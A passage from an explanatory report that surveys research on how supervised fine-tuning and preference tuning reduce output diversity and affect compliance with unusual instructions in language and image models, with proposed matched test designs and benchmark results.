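The food metaphors also made the model's choices more varied, even though it never used the food vehicles, an effect the paper makes little of. In a repeat of the experiment that updated all the model's weights, one food metaphor per topic reduced the favourite's share for all five topics. Photographs fell from 79% of the nostalgia metaphors to 32%, and rivers from 57% of the time metaphors to 39%. With 100 samples per topic, the smallest drops could be chance, but the 47-point drop for photographs could not. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more diverse SFT data might not directly solve the problem, but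 this result suggests that it could help.

#### Sameness in base models

If the favourites already exist in the base model, the right prompt should make the model produce them without any tuning. Fortier and colleagues tried three prompts on the Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models. The first, a plain prompt, began "Here is a metaphor about time". The second gave three well-known metaphors as examples. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt, so the model was continuing a chatbot's reply.

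Metaphors were most varied after the plain prompt and most similar after the chatbot opening. After that opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Metaphors for nostalgia converged much less, with the most common ones making up between 16% and 31%.

Yang and colleagues obtained a similar result by a different method. As the Llama 3 70B base model wrote a reply, they had a smaller tuned model supply a single word whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of these words came early in the reply, and they were enough to lower the base model's branching factor afterwards.

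These results show that a base model can produce chatbot-like sameness, but they don't show that SFT simply uncovers a fixed preference. In Llama, the favourite metaphor differed between the prompted base model and the fine-tuned model for three of the five topics. For language, it changed from a bridge to a map. The metaphors also depended on the examples in the prompt. In one test, when the examples were common metaphors, rivers and thieves made up 99% of the metaphors for time. When the examples were less conventional, they made up 29%, and the rest were spread over 26 other images.

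Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, describe how SFT might select among such patterns. They gave Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit, each introduced in 100 different ways. The base models' preferences depended heavily on the introduction. After SFT, the introduction hardly mattered, and the model's choices closely matched those the base model had made after one particular introduction. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated probability on options that were already common.

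Some of that match comes from the method, which searches the 100 base distributions for the one closest to the SFT model's. The loss of sensitivity to the introduction doesn't depend on that search. It is a separate kind of narrowing from repeated answers to one prompt. It also isn't a failure to follow instructions, because an introduction such as "drum roll... your lucky number is:" contains no request for different numbers.

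To interpret a large loss of variety at SFT, a tester can sample the base model with a plain prompt, with a few examples and with a chatbot opening. If the chatbot opening alone makes the base model nearly as uniform as the SFT model, most of the apparent loss comes from taking on the role of an assistant. Any remaining difference between the two models is a better estimate of how much the SFT examples added to the loss. The base model's uniformity may not come from ordinary human text, however. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converges so readily because its pretraining data included more chatbot-like text, which may itself come from tuned models.

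### Where the two accounts conflict and where they fit

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety to collect SFT answers from many different models. Fortier and colleagues doubt that changing the SFT data will be enough, because the preferences come from pretraining.

The difference in scale explains much of this disagreement. One odd metaphor among a thousand examples is a very weak change, while Think's SFT data contained millions of answers that shared the habits of two teachers. Seven sandwiches in a thousand examples is the same proportion as about 16,000 examples in Think's data, and a phrase that a teacher often used could easily appear that many times. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes to the data as a whole.

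Think and Instruct were trained by different routes but kept similar shares of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when and how sharply variety falls, but not how much remains at the end. The similar end points could result from a shared set of preferences from pretraining, or from the later tuning stages, which the two routes largely share. Comparing two routes from one base model cannot distinguish these explanations.

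### When the training text comes from a teacher

An experiment on summaries shows more directly how a student model picks up its teacher model's tendencies. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested how well it transferred to news articles. Some versions were trained on human text and human preferences. Others were trained to prefer a larger model's summaries of the news articles over the original human ones.

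The version trained only with SFT on the Reddit data scored 0.46 for variety of meaning. Adding DPO reduced this to 0.24, so preference tuning can nearly halve variety even without teacher-written data. Training on teacher-written data with methods that learn from a fixed set of examples, such as DPO, lowered the score to between 0.07 and 0.08.

Reading the outputs showed that some summaries of unrelated articles opened with "The article discusses" and followed the same template to the end. About 10% of the student's summaries fit this template, compared with 10.5% of the teacher's and 0.2% of the human ones. An automatic judge still gave these models some of the highest scores, because it scored each summary separately and each one was fluent.

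The outcome depended on more than the teacher's text. Models trained with SFT on the same text, and then with reinforcement learning on their own outputs, scored 0.22 (PPO) and 0.25 (GRPO). Low variety may also be acceptable in this task, since sixteen summaries of one news article should report the same facts.

### The responsible stage varies between models

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of Olmo 2 on story writing at different training stages. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. The two models' training recipes may also differ, so size is not necessarily the cause.

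They also tested public checkpoints that share an SFT stage but differ in their preference-tuning method. SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO each reduced it only a little further, to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest outputs avoided part of that further loss. This agrees with the results for PPO and GRPO in the summary experiment, although one pipeline is not enough to rank the methods.

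The branching factor counts possible next tokens, so it would not detect a change in ideas that left the number of possible wordings the same. A tester who wants to attribute repetitive plots to a training stage needs to confirm the result by measuring how much the outputs vary in meaning.

### Models that vary too much

Tuned models are not always too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people using a collision ratio, which is the probability that two of a model's answers to a prompt match, divided by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model varies too little, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much (over-dispersion). Exact matches are too rare for computer programs, so the ratio there uses average similarity in structure.

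The paper tested four small, instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models. On survey questions, three of them had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they varied much less than people in the same demographic group. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. On programming problems, the two Gemma models varied too little and the two Qwen models too much, with typical ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety could have come from mistakes, because the human programs were all correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

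SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could move the ratios further from 1, and one raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back towards 1.

A simple bound explains why enough data should help. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers, $q$ is the model's distribution and $C$ is the probability that two answers match, then

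$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A model that fits the human distribution closely must therefore have about the right amount of variety. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two matching probabilities differ by at most 0.1. But a model can have the right amount of variety and still fit the distribution poorly. If 70% of people say yes and the model says yes 30% of the time, the matching probability is 0.58 for both and the ratio is exactly 1, although the model favors the minority answer.

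The bound also explains how SFT can narrow one model and broaden another. SFT teaches a model to match the variety of its training answers as well as their content. A model that fits those answers perfectly reproduces a narrow range if two similar models wrote them, and a much wider range if thousands of people did.

### Counting only good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to the usual account in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. When they counted only high-quality outputs, preference-tuned models could show more variety than base models and models with SFT alone. A base model produces many different outputs, but the bad ones are of little use.

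This is compatible with the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues found among correct answers. A tuned model fails less often, so it can produce more distinct good answers in total even if those answers are more alike. In Olmo 3, the greater reliability did not make up for the narrowing on most of the checkable tasks. By the Vendi score, the base model's correct answers amounted to about 1.7 different ones, and the finished models' to between 1.3 and 1.6. But those tasks leave little room for variety, and the result could be different for stories. A tester should report both the number of distinct acceptable outputs and the average difference between them.

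### What the evidence supports about each cause

The largest loss of variety often appears during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which can make answers very similar before any preference tuning starts. But the second round of SFT in Olmo 3 restored variety, and SFT on human answers corrected models that were too uniform, so SFT does not inevitably reduce variety. Some of the loss probably comes from moving the model into the role of an assistant, which a prompt can also do.

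**Preference tuning.** DPO often reduces variety further, and the reduction is large when SFT has left variety to remove. In the larger Olmo 2 model, DPO removed more variety than SFT did. Typicality bias in the ratings could contribute, but none of these experiments isolates it, because they compare whole training stages rather than raters. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning on checkable answers slightly increased variety in some cases and slightly reduced it in others.

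The evidence that training on text written by a teacher model narrows the student's output is strong for summaries, where the student used the teacher's template almost as often as the teacher did. Whether using more teachers would preserve variety remains untested. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or eight teachers or from people, and keep the number and length of answers equal. Running the same DPO stage on each copy would then show whether any extra variety survives preference tuning.

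## Testing whether a tuned language model follows unusual instructions

After measuring variety at each training stage, a tester still has to make unusual requests and check the answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,012 test items for this, most of which go against habits that models learn in tuning. Newer models still fail many of them. In results published in 2026 with ByteDance's *Seed2.0* model family, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 80.9 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3 Pro (79.6) and Seed2.0 Pro (78.9). Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 72.4 and 72.3.

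In the same results, GPT-5.2 scores 96.9 on COLLIE, which tests more ordinary constraints, such as writing an exact number of words. The difference of almost 25 points may not come from the unusual instructions, because the two tests set different tasks and one set may be harder. ByteDance helped to create Inverse IFEval, so its own model's score needs some caution.

### Eight reversed habits

The researchers listed habits common in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, such as tidy formatting and commented code, and reversed them to get eight kinds of test item.

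| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice sum whose four options are all wrong |
| Intentional textual flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typos |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments or other text |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Ten easy questions, of which the model must get only five right |
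| Instructional induction | A question that looks like a standard speed problem but doesn't depend on speed |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | A series of questions, all withdrawn except the last |
| Counterfactual answering | A question about a passage that credits H. G. Wells with *The Hound of the Baskervilles* |

Specialists wrote the first questions and kept only those that every reviewer approved. Language models then generated more, covering 23 subjects in all, and experts checked the results. Half the questions are in English and half in Chinese.

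Language models also judge the answers. The first judge agreed with scores verified by human experts 88% of the time. Choosing a separate judge model and prompt for each kind of instruction raised agreement to 98%.

In the original English results, OpenAI's o3-high scored 75.66 and GPT-5-high scored 73.72. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons before answering, scored 54.22, and the "Instruct" version, which does not, scored 40.28. Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked 5th on IFEval, the ordinary test of format instructions, but 15th on Inverse IFEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-high ranked near the top of both.

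The researchers conclude that reasoning helps a model override its default behavior. The Qwen comparison is weak evidence for this because the two versions are separate models with different tuning. The Thinking version also did worse on question correction, scoring 5.93 against the other version's 34.81. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 provides a better test because the same model can run with or without reasoning. It scored higher with reasoning on.

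Most of the failures do not seem to come from a lack of skill. When the researchers drew 32 answers to each instruction and kept the best, four of the five models they tried scored close to 90 or above. But drawing more answers also gives the judge more chances to pass a bad one by mistake. If a judge passed 2% of bad answers at random, a model that never complied would still have a 48% chance of at least one pass in 32 attempts.

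### Why these scores cannot show that tuning is to blame

*Inverse IFEval* compares tuned models only with one another, so its results can't show whether tuning caused the failures or just left them uncorrected. The researchers take the poor results of "fine-tuned" models such as Qwen3-235B Instruct as a sign that the benchmark works as intended, but o3 and the other high scorers were also tuned. A base model might do worse than any of them.

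Some of the instructions are also hard for reasons unrelated to habit. When asked for one, two and three typos in successive sentences, Claude 4 Opus put four in the last sentence. The model was clearly able and willing to misspell words, but it miscounted. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a numbered list after being told to "strictly avoid using bullet point format". The researchers count this as a failure, although someone could reasonably read the instruction as allowing numbered lists.

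Three of the eight kinds are a poor fit for a test of unusual requests. Question correction doesn't ask the model to look for an error, and instructional induction is a trick question. Requests for wrong answers are clear, but they conflict with training for accuracy, which developers have good reason to keep. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on them in English. The table shows the English scores recalculated without these three kinds, with the rest weighted by their number of items.

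| Model | All eight kinds | Five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 54.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40.3 | 45.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B gains more than 10 points and comes close to GPT-5-high, so much of its apparent failure to follow unusual instructions came from not giving wrong answers when instructed to. Qwen3-235B Instruct still does badly. Its separate scores for code without comments and for formatting are less certain, because the overall scores add up only if the published item counts for those two categories are swapped. One of the tables probably has the wrong labels.

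### Learning a new pattern from examples

Sorensen and colleagues did compare base models with tuned ones, using a different kind of unusual task. They define *in-context steerability* as the ability to use information in the prompt to override prior expectations and match a new distribution of outputs. For example, a model might have to use several of a person's survey answers to predict their next one, which may not be the most common answer.

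The researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept the best result, so an awkward format is unlikely to explain a poor score. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task very close to what tuning teaches.

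On ordinary capability tasks, however, where the prompts also included examples, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Tuned models can therefore still use examples when a task has a standard correct answer, though they have more trouble when the examples should change their predictions.

Sorensen and colleagues also measured loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, loss was higher after tuning in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, loss rose in 11 of 25 comparisons, fell in 3 and did not change significantly in the other 11.

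Overconfidence alone can give one model a higher loss than another, even if both follow the evidence in the prompt to the right answer equally often. Suppose two models each choose correctly on 40% of four-option questions. One gives its choice a probability of 40% and each alternative 20%, for a loss of 1.33. The other gives its choice 97% and each alternative 1%, for a loss of 2.78.

The results for individual answers to the World Values Survey show how far the two measures can separate:

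| Model | Accuracy before and after tuning | Loss before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 |

Llama lost the most accuracy but had by far the smallest rise in loss, so most of the increase for Gemma and Qwen probably comes from overconfidence. A tester can check this by finding the temperature that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of questions, then measuring loss again at that temperature. This removes general overconfidence without changing which option the model ranks first. Any remaining increase is better evidence that the model fails to adapt.

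A fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model disobeyed, because the examples only imply what the next answer should be and the model may have misread the pattern. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning creates strong prior expectations that examples cannot easily override. They also suggest that the cause could be too much training on tasks with a single right answer, or on particular benchmarks. Their experiment does not separate these explanations.

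### Requests to be unpredictable

A request for a random number is an explicit request for variety. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four tuned versions for "a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10", collecting 1,500 valid answers from each at two model sizes. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were generally at least about ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

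The models spread their answers more evenly when they wrote ten numbers in one reply. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned versions used the numbers more evenly than the base model did. But they achieved this partly by avoiding repeats. Every tuned model's sequences most often had no repeated number, which should happen by chance in only about one in 650 sequences. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as random ones do.

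West and Potts then had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and counter the most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, while Meta's own tuned version lost 50 more. In a hiding game with seven places, the base model won 51 more rounds per hundred than it lost, while Meta's tuned version lost 38 more than it won. West and Potts explained the game in the prompts and asked for a move, but did not ask the models to be unpredictable. The tuned models' loss of default diversity hurt their play, but they did not ignore an instruction.

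The same is true of the paper's poetry test. In a small contest with human judges, base models wrote the most original poems, while tuned models tended to write more pleasant ones. A request for a poem does not specify whether originality or pleasantness matters more.

Among these experiments, the random-number test comes closest to showing that tuning reduces compliance, because it compares versions of one base model on an explicit request. But it is a special case, because any single 7 is a valid answer and the bias shows only across many answers. For most unusual requests, such as one for a poem without rhymes, a single answer can show whether the model complied.

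### Changing the rules of a game

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) made a task unfamiliar while barely changing it. They described a football penalty shootout with five shots for each team and asked the model who had won. A team ordinarily scores by hitting the net, but under one set of "absurd" rules it scored by missing. In both cases, the model only has to count events and compare two totals. Under another set of rules, the team with the fewest points won.

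Albright and colleagues gave 14 tuned models 100 matches under each set of rules, without worked examples. The two reasoning models made no mistakes under any rules. The table shows average accuracy for the other twelve, grouped by price.

| Models without reasoning | Hits score | Misses score | Fewest points wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheaper models | 98.8% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Seven more expensive models | 93.7% | 84.6% | 91.0% |

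Changing the rules therefore had little effect on most models, and a few models produced the worst results. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48% when misses earned points. GPT-4.1 mini got 100% under that rule but fell to 78% when the lowest score won, so a model can evidently handle one reversal of a familiar rule and have trouble with another.

These errors do not show that the models fell back on the ordinary rules. Albright and colleagues note that the models were less certain when they were wrong, and that the mistakes could have been random. A model that always counted hits when the rules scored misses would be right only when the teams tied, in about 25% of matches. Gemma's 48% accuracy is well above that, so it did not consistently use the ordinary rule. Counting how many of its wrong answers matched the ordinary rule's winner would show whether it sometimes fell back on that rule.

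Adding three worked examples lowered average accuracy under every set of rules, including the ordinary ones. But the researchers drew the questions for that test from the half that models had found hardest, so the examples may explain little of the drop. The study also included no base models, so it cannot show whether tuning made the reversed rules harder to follow.

### Judges that choose the ordinary answer

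A language model used as a judge can wrongly mark another model as failing to follow instructions. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested such judges in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They showed each judge two answers and asked which one followed the instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time.

One set of instructions asked for sums in base 9, where 75 + 48 is 134. The wrong answer claimed to use base 9 but did the sum in base 10, giving 123. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the correct answer only 21.3% of the time, much worse than chance. When the instruction was to use base 10 for the same sums, it chose correctly 63.9% of the time. The researchers had picked sums that GPT-4 got wrong in base 9 even after seeing up to four worked examples, so the 21.3% figure is closer to a worst case than an average.

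The problem almost disappeared when GPT-4 first wrote down what a good answer should contain and produced its own answer. Its accuracy rose to 93.5% in base 9 and 94.4% in base 10.

Weaker judges also had trouble with instructions that asked for an unhelpful answer. One 2023 version of ChatGPT chose correctly in 20.3% of these cases, compared with 99.2% when the instruction asked for a helpful answer. The unhelpful cases were selected to mislead ChatGPT, which exaggerates the difference. GPT-4 chose correctly in 97.5% of the unhelpful cases.

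Newer judges can do well on odd instructions, as the 98% accuracy in *Inverse IFEval* shows. But overall accuracy is not enough if a judge makes different mistakes on ordinary and unusual requests. Let $a$ be the share of compliant answers that a judge passes, $b$ the share of noncompliant answers that it passes, and $c$ the true compliance rate. The measured rate is then

$$m=b+(a-b)\,c$$

Suppose a model complies with 90% of both ordinary and unusual requests, and the judge passes 2% of noncompliant answers. If the judge passes 98% of compliant answers to ordinary requests but only 85% of compliant answers to unusual ones, the measured compliance rates are 88.4% and 76.7%, a gap of nearly 12 points that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

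To correct for this, the tester can have people label a sample of answers to each kind of request, then use the labels to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each kind and calculate $c=(m-b)/(a-b)$. If a program can check for the requested feature, the tester can avoid the problem by using that program.

### A matched test across checkpoints

Testing whether tuning makes a model less likely to follow unusual requests requires a base model for comparison, as in West and Potts's work, and closely matched tasks, as in Absurd World. The following design uses both.

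1. Write about 200 pairs of requests that differ only in whether the requested feature is usual. One pair could ask for a short poem that rhymes and a short poem that doesn't. Another could ask for five pieces of advice as a list and as a single paragraph. Leave out requests for falsehoods and anything a safety rule might block.
2. Check that both requests in a pair are equally difficult. Have people do the tasks, and drop pairs in which one takes clearly longer or produces more mistakes. Base 9 and base 10 sums would fail this check.
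3. Add a third prompt to each pair that leaves the feature open, such as "Write a short poem". This measures the model's default.
4. Run all three prompts on the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of one model family, at the same sampling settings, with ten or more answers per prompt. Use several wordings, since Samanta and colleagues found that base models are sensitive to them. Choose the prompt format for each checkpoint on a separate set of requests.
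5. Sort failures into answers with the usual feature, other mistakes and refusals. Only the first group suggests that the model fell back on a habit.

For each checkpoint, subtract compliance with unusual requests from compliance with ordinary ones. This is the *compliance gap*. The main result is how much the gap changes from the base model to the tuned one:

$$D=(C_{\text{ordinary}}-C_{\text{unusual}})_{\text{tuned}}-(C_{\text{ordinary}}-C_{\text{unusual}})_{\text{base}}$$

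A positive $D$ means that the gap widened. Subtracting the base model's gap also removes a difference in difficulty that affects every checkpoint by the same amount. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Checkpoint | Ordinary requests | Unusual requests | Compliance gap | Change from base ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 50% | 10 points | – |
| After SFT | 85% | 70% | 15 points | +5 |
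| After DPO | 92% | 68% | 24 points | +14 |
| Final | 94% | 76% | 18 points | +8 |

In this example, tuning raised compliance with unusual requests from 50% to 76%. Compliance with ordinary requests rose even more, so the gap between the two grew by 8 points. DPO was the only stage that reduced compliance with unusual requests, from 70% to 68%. Readers would miss the overall improvement if a report gave only the gap, and the drop at DPO if it gave only the base and final rates for unusual requests.

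The gap can be misleading when compliance is close to 0% or 100%. If the final model complied with 95% of ordinary requests and 90% of unusual ones, the gap would have shrunk from 10 points to 5, but the odds of compliance would be 2.1 times as high for ordinary requests, up from 1.5 times in the base model. A tester should report both the gap and the odds ratio, and note if they change in opposite directions. If the base model fails nearly all requests of both kinds, its gap is not very informative, and the SFT checkpoint is a better baseline for judging the later stages.

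Resampling whole pairs, with each pair's answers and checkpoints kept together, gives the uncertainty in $D$. If the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 50 points across pairs, 200 pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The 8-point change in the example would then be only just distinguishable from zero.

The open prompts help explain a change in the gap, because a model can satisfy an ordinary request by accident. Suppose a model ignores 10% of requests and gives its default answer instead. If 70% of its default poems rhyme, it complies with 97% of requests for rhyme and 93% of requests for no rhyme. If tuning makes every default poem rhyme, but the model still ignores 10% of requests, those rates become 100% and 90%. The gap grows from 4 points to 10 only because the default poems have become less varied.

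In this simple case, the share of ignored requests is 2 minus the sum of the two compliance rates, or 0.10 both before and after tuning. If that share also rises, the model has become less responsive to the prompt itself. Comparing pairs then directly tests whether the two faults are connected. If narrowing causes the model to ignore requests, the share ignored should rise most for the features whose defaults narrowed most. If it rises just as much where the defaults stayed varied, another effect of tuning is more likely the cause.

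## Testing an image model with and without the feature named in the prompt

Testers can run the same kind of matched test on image models as on language models, comparing the pictures from a prompt that doesn't specify a feature with those from a prompt that names it. Teotia and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, turned this into a method called DIMCIM, named after its Does-It Metric, which measures default diversity, and its Can-It Metric, which measures how well a model produces a feature on request. The glass tables and closed-winged birds described earlier come from their study.

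### How the two scores work

The test starts with a concept, such as a table, and a list of features of one type, such as the materials wood, glass and metal.

1. Write an open prompt that mentions no material ("A table in a living room") and a prompt that names each material ("A glass table in a living room").
2. Generate many pictures from each prompt.
3. For every picture and every material, ask a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, a question such as "Does this figure show a glass table?" The probability it gives to "Yes", known as VQAScore, is the picture's score for glass. The question leaves out the living room because the background would affect the answer.
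4. Average each material's scores over all the pictures from a prompt, then subtract the average for the other materials.

For a prompt $p$ and a feature $a$ on a list of $k$ features, the result is

$$S(p,a)=\bar s(p,a)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\bar s(p,b)$$

where $\bar s(p,a)$ is the average score for $a$ in the pictures from $p$. A positive $S$ means that the pictures show this feature more than the others on the list. The two metrics average $S$ over all concepts and features:

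$$\text{Does-It}=1-\text{mean}\,\big|S(p_{\text{open}},a)\big|,\qquad \text{Can-It}=\text{mean}\,S(p_a,a)$$

Here $p_{\text{open}}$ leaves the feature open and $p_a$ names it. In this example, the average scores are invented:

| Prompt | Wood | Glass | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A table" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "A wooden table" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "A glass table" | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| "A metal table" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

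For the open prompt, $S$ is 0.75 for wood, −0.45 for glass and −0.30 for metal. Does-It is the average of their absolute values, 0.50. For the three prompts that name a material, $S$ for that material is 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65, which gives a Can-It of 0.75. This model has a strong default but usually draws the material the prompt asks for.

Neither score is a percentage of pictures. With $k$ materials on the list, a model that drew only wooden tables would get a Does-It of $1-2/k$ from a perfect judge, which is 0.33 for three materials and 0.80 for ten, so scores are comparable only when the lists of features are the same. A judge that could not distinguish the materials and gave each one 0.5 for every picture would produce a perfect Does-It of 1.

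### Results for four models

Teotia and colleagues built their benchmark from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. A language model removed features from the captions to make open prompts, then added them back one at a time. The benchmark covers 30 concepts and 494 features, with 930 open prompts and 14,641 prompts that name a feature. The language model skipped features that would make a caption unnatural, so most of the requests are ordinary or merely uncommon.

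They generated 30 pictures for each prompt that named a feature, and the same total number from the open prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The paper concludes that larger models follow requests better and have less varied defaults. Does-It scores fall steadily as model size increases, but the largest model has a lower Can-It score than LDM3.5L. The models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the cause of these differences.

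Changing the guidance scale on a single model gives a cleaner comparison. These are the results for Flow-Int:

| Guidance scale | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |

Stronger guidance reduced default variety and improved compliance. Both can happen because guidance amplifies whatever the prompt adds to the picture. Most of the change came as guidance rose from 2.0 to 5.0. Over the whole range, Can-It rose by 0.054, almost as much as the gap between Flow-Int and LDM3.5L. These are averages over thousands of prompts, so compliance with some features could have fallen.

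### Features that models fail to draw on request

All four models drew named colours, patterns, materials and dog breeds well, even when those features rarely appeared unprompted. They did badly when prompted to leave something out. Most suitcases "without wheels" had wheels, and the models also tended to add unwanted tusks and blankets. None of the models could draw an upside-down bowl. Other failures varied between models. FLUX.1-dev mostly drew intact umbrellas when prompted for broken ones, and it did poorly with boats on land, which smaller models drew well.

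Low default diversity can't explain why the models had trouble drawing closed-winged birds and full refrigerators when asked, because the same models drew them when the prompt didn't mention closed wings or a full refrigerator.

The model's defaults closely follow its training pictures. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on a single public dataset, then scored the training pictures for the same features as the generated ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85. Exceptions included flying birds, which were fairly common in the training data but rare in the model's default pictures. The same vision-language model scored both sets, so any tendency to detect wood where there is none would raise the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show whether the model exaggerated imbalances in the training data. It could still be high if 60% of the tables in the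 training pictures were wooden, compared with 95% of those the model drew.

### Words the model does not recognise

Some prompts produce a default image because the model associates no picture with the words. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The researchers wrote 130 prompts that the model was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Among the 520 pictures generated, they found ten images that recurred across unrelated prompts. One was a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat.

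The researchers used the same random seed, which fixes the starting noise, for every prompt. With other seeds, the same prompt gave different stock pictures that shared only some of their subjects, so part of the similarity between pictures came from using the same seed. Adding a style such as cubism changed the look of a stock picture but kept its subject. In longer prompts, the model drew the words it recognised and often left out the others.

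To look for the same effect in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from prompts of 25 characters or fewer. About 4.8% of the pictures belonged to a group of similar pictures with dissimilar prompts. This is not an estimate for Midjourney as a whole, because the sample excluded longer prompts. None of the ten original stock pictures appeared in this larger set.

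These failures mostly reflect missing vocabulary rather than overridden requests. Midjourney can draw dogs, for example, but it produced stock pictures for the prompt "aso", the Tagalog word for "dog", because it hadn't learned the word.

### Prompts that change the laws of nature

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that every model should understand but that contradict ordinary experience. Its benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios from school-level science and sociology, each with three prompts. For example, the first prompt might ask for an apple falling from a tree. The second would say that gravity pulls upwards and that the apple rises into the sky. The third would give only the new law, and the model would have to infer what happens to the apple.

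A vision-language model scored each picture from 0 to 1, mainly on whether it showed the required result. These are the scores from one of the two judges, Qwen3-VL:

| Model | Ordinary scene | New law, result stated | New law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
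| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Six other open models | 0.74–0.82 | 0.30–0.38 | 0.19–0.23 |

The scoring exaggerates the drop from the first column to the second. The researchers told Qwen3-VL to be balanced about ordinary scenes but to look for flaws in the others. If a model's ordinary picture scored below 0.5, its other two pictures for that scenario automatically got zero. The stricter instructions can't explain the whole drop, because scores also fell sharply with the second judge, Gemini-3-Pro, which had milder instructions. Its scores fell from 0.93 to 0.76 for Nano Banana Pro and from 0.83 to 0.48 for FLUX.2-dev.

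Lei and colleagues suggest that strong knowledge of the real world may make it harder for models to depict altered scenes. Their example is Qwen-Image, which beat FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes but did worse once the law changed. Across all 14 models, though, the four best at ordinary scenes were also the best at altered ones.

Three further tests on the ten open models suggest that reverting to the ordinary scene is only part of the problem:

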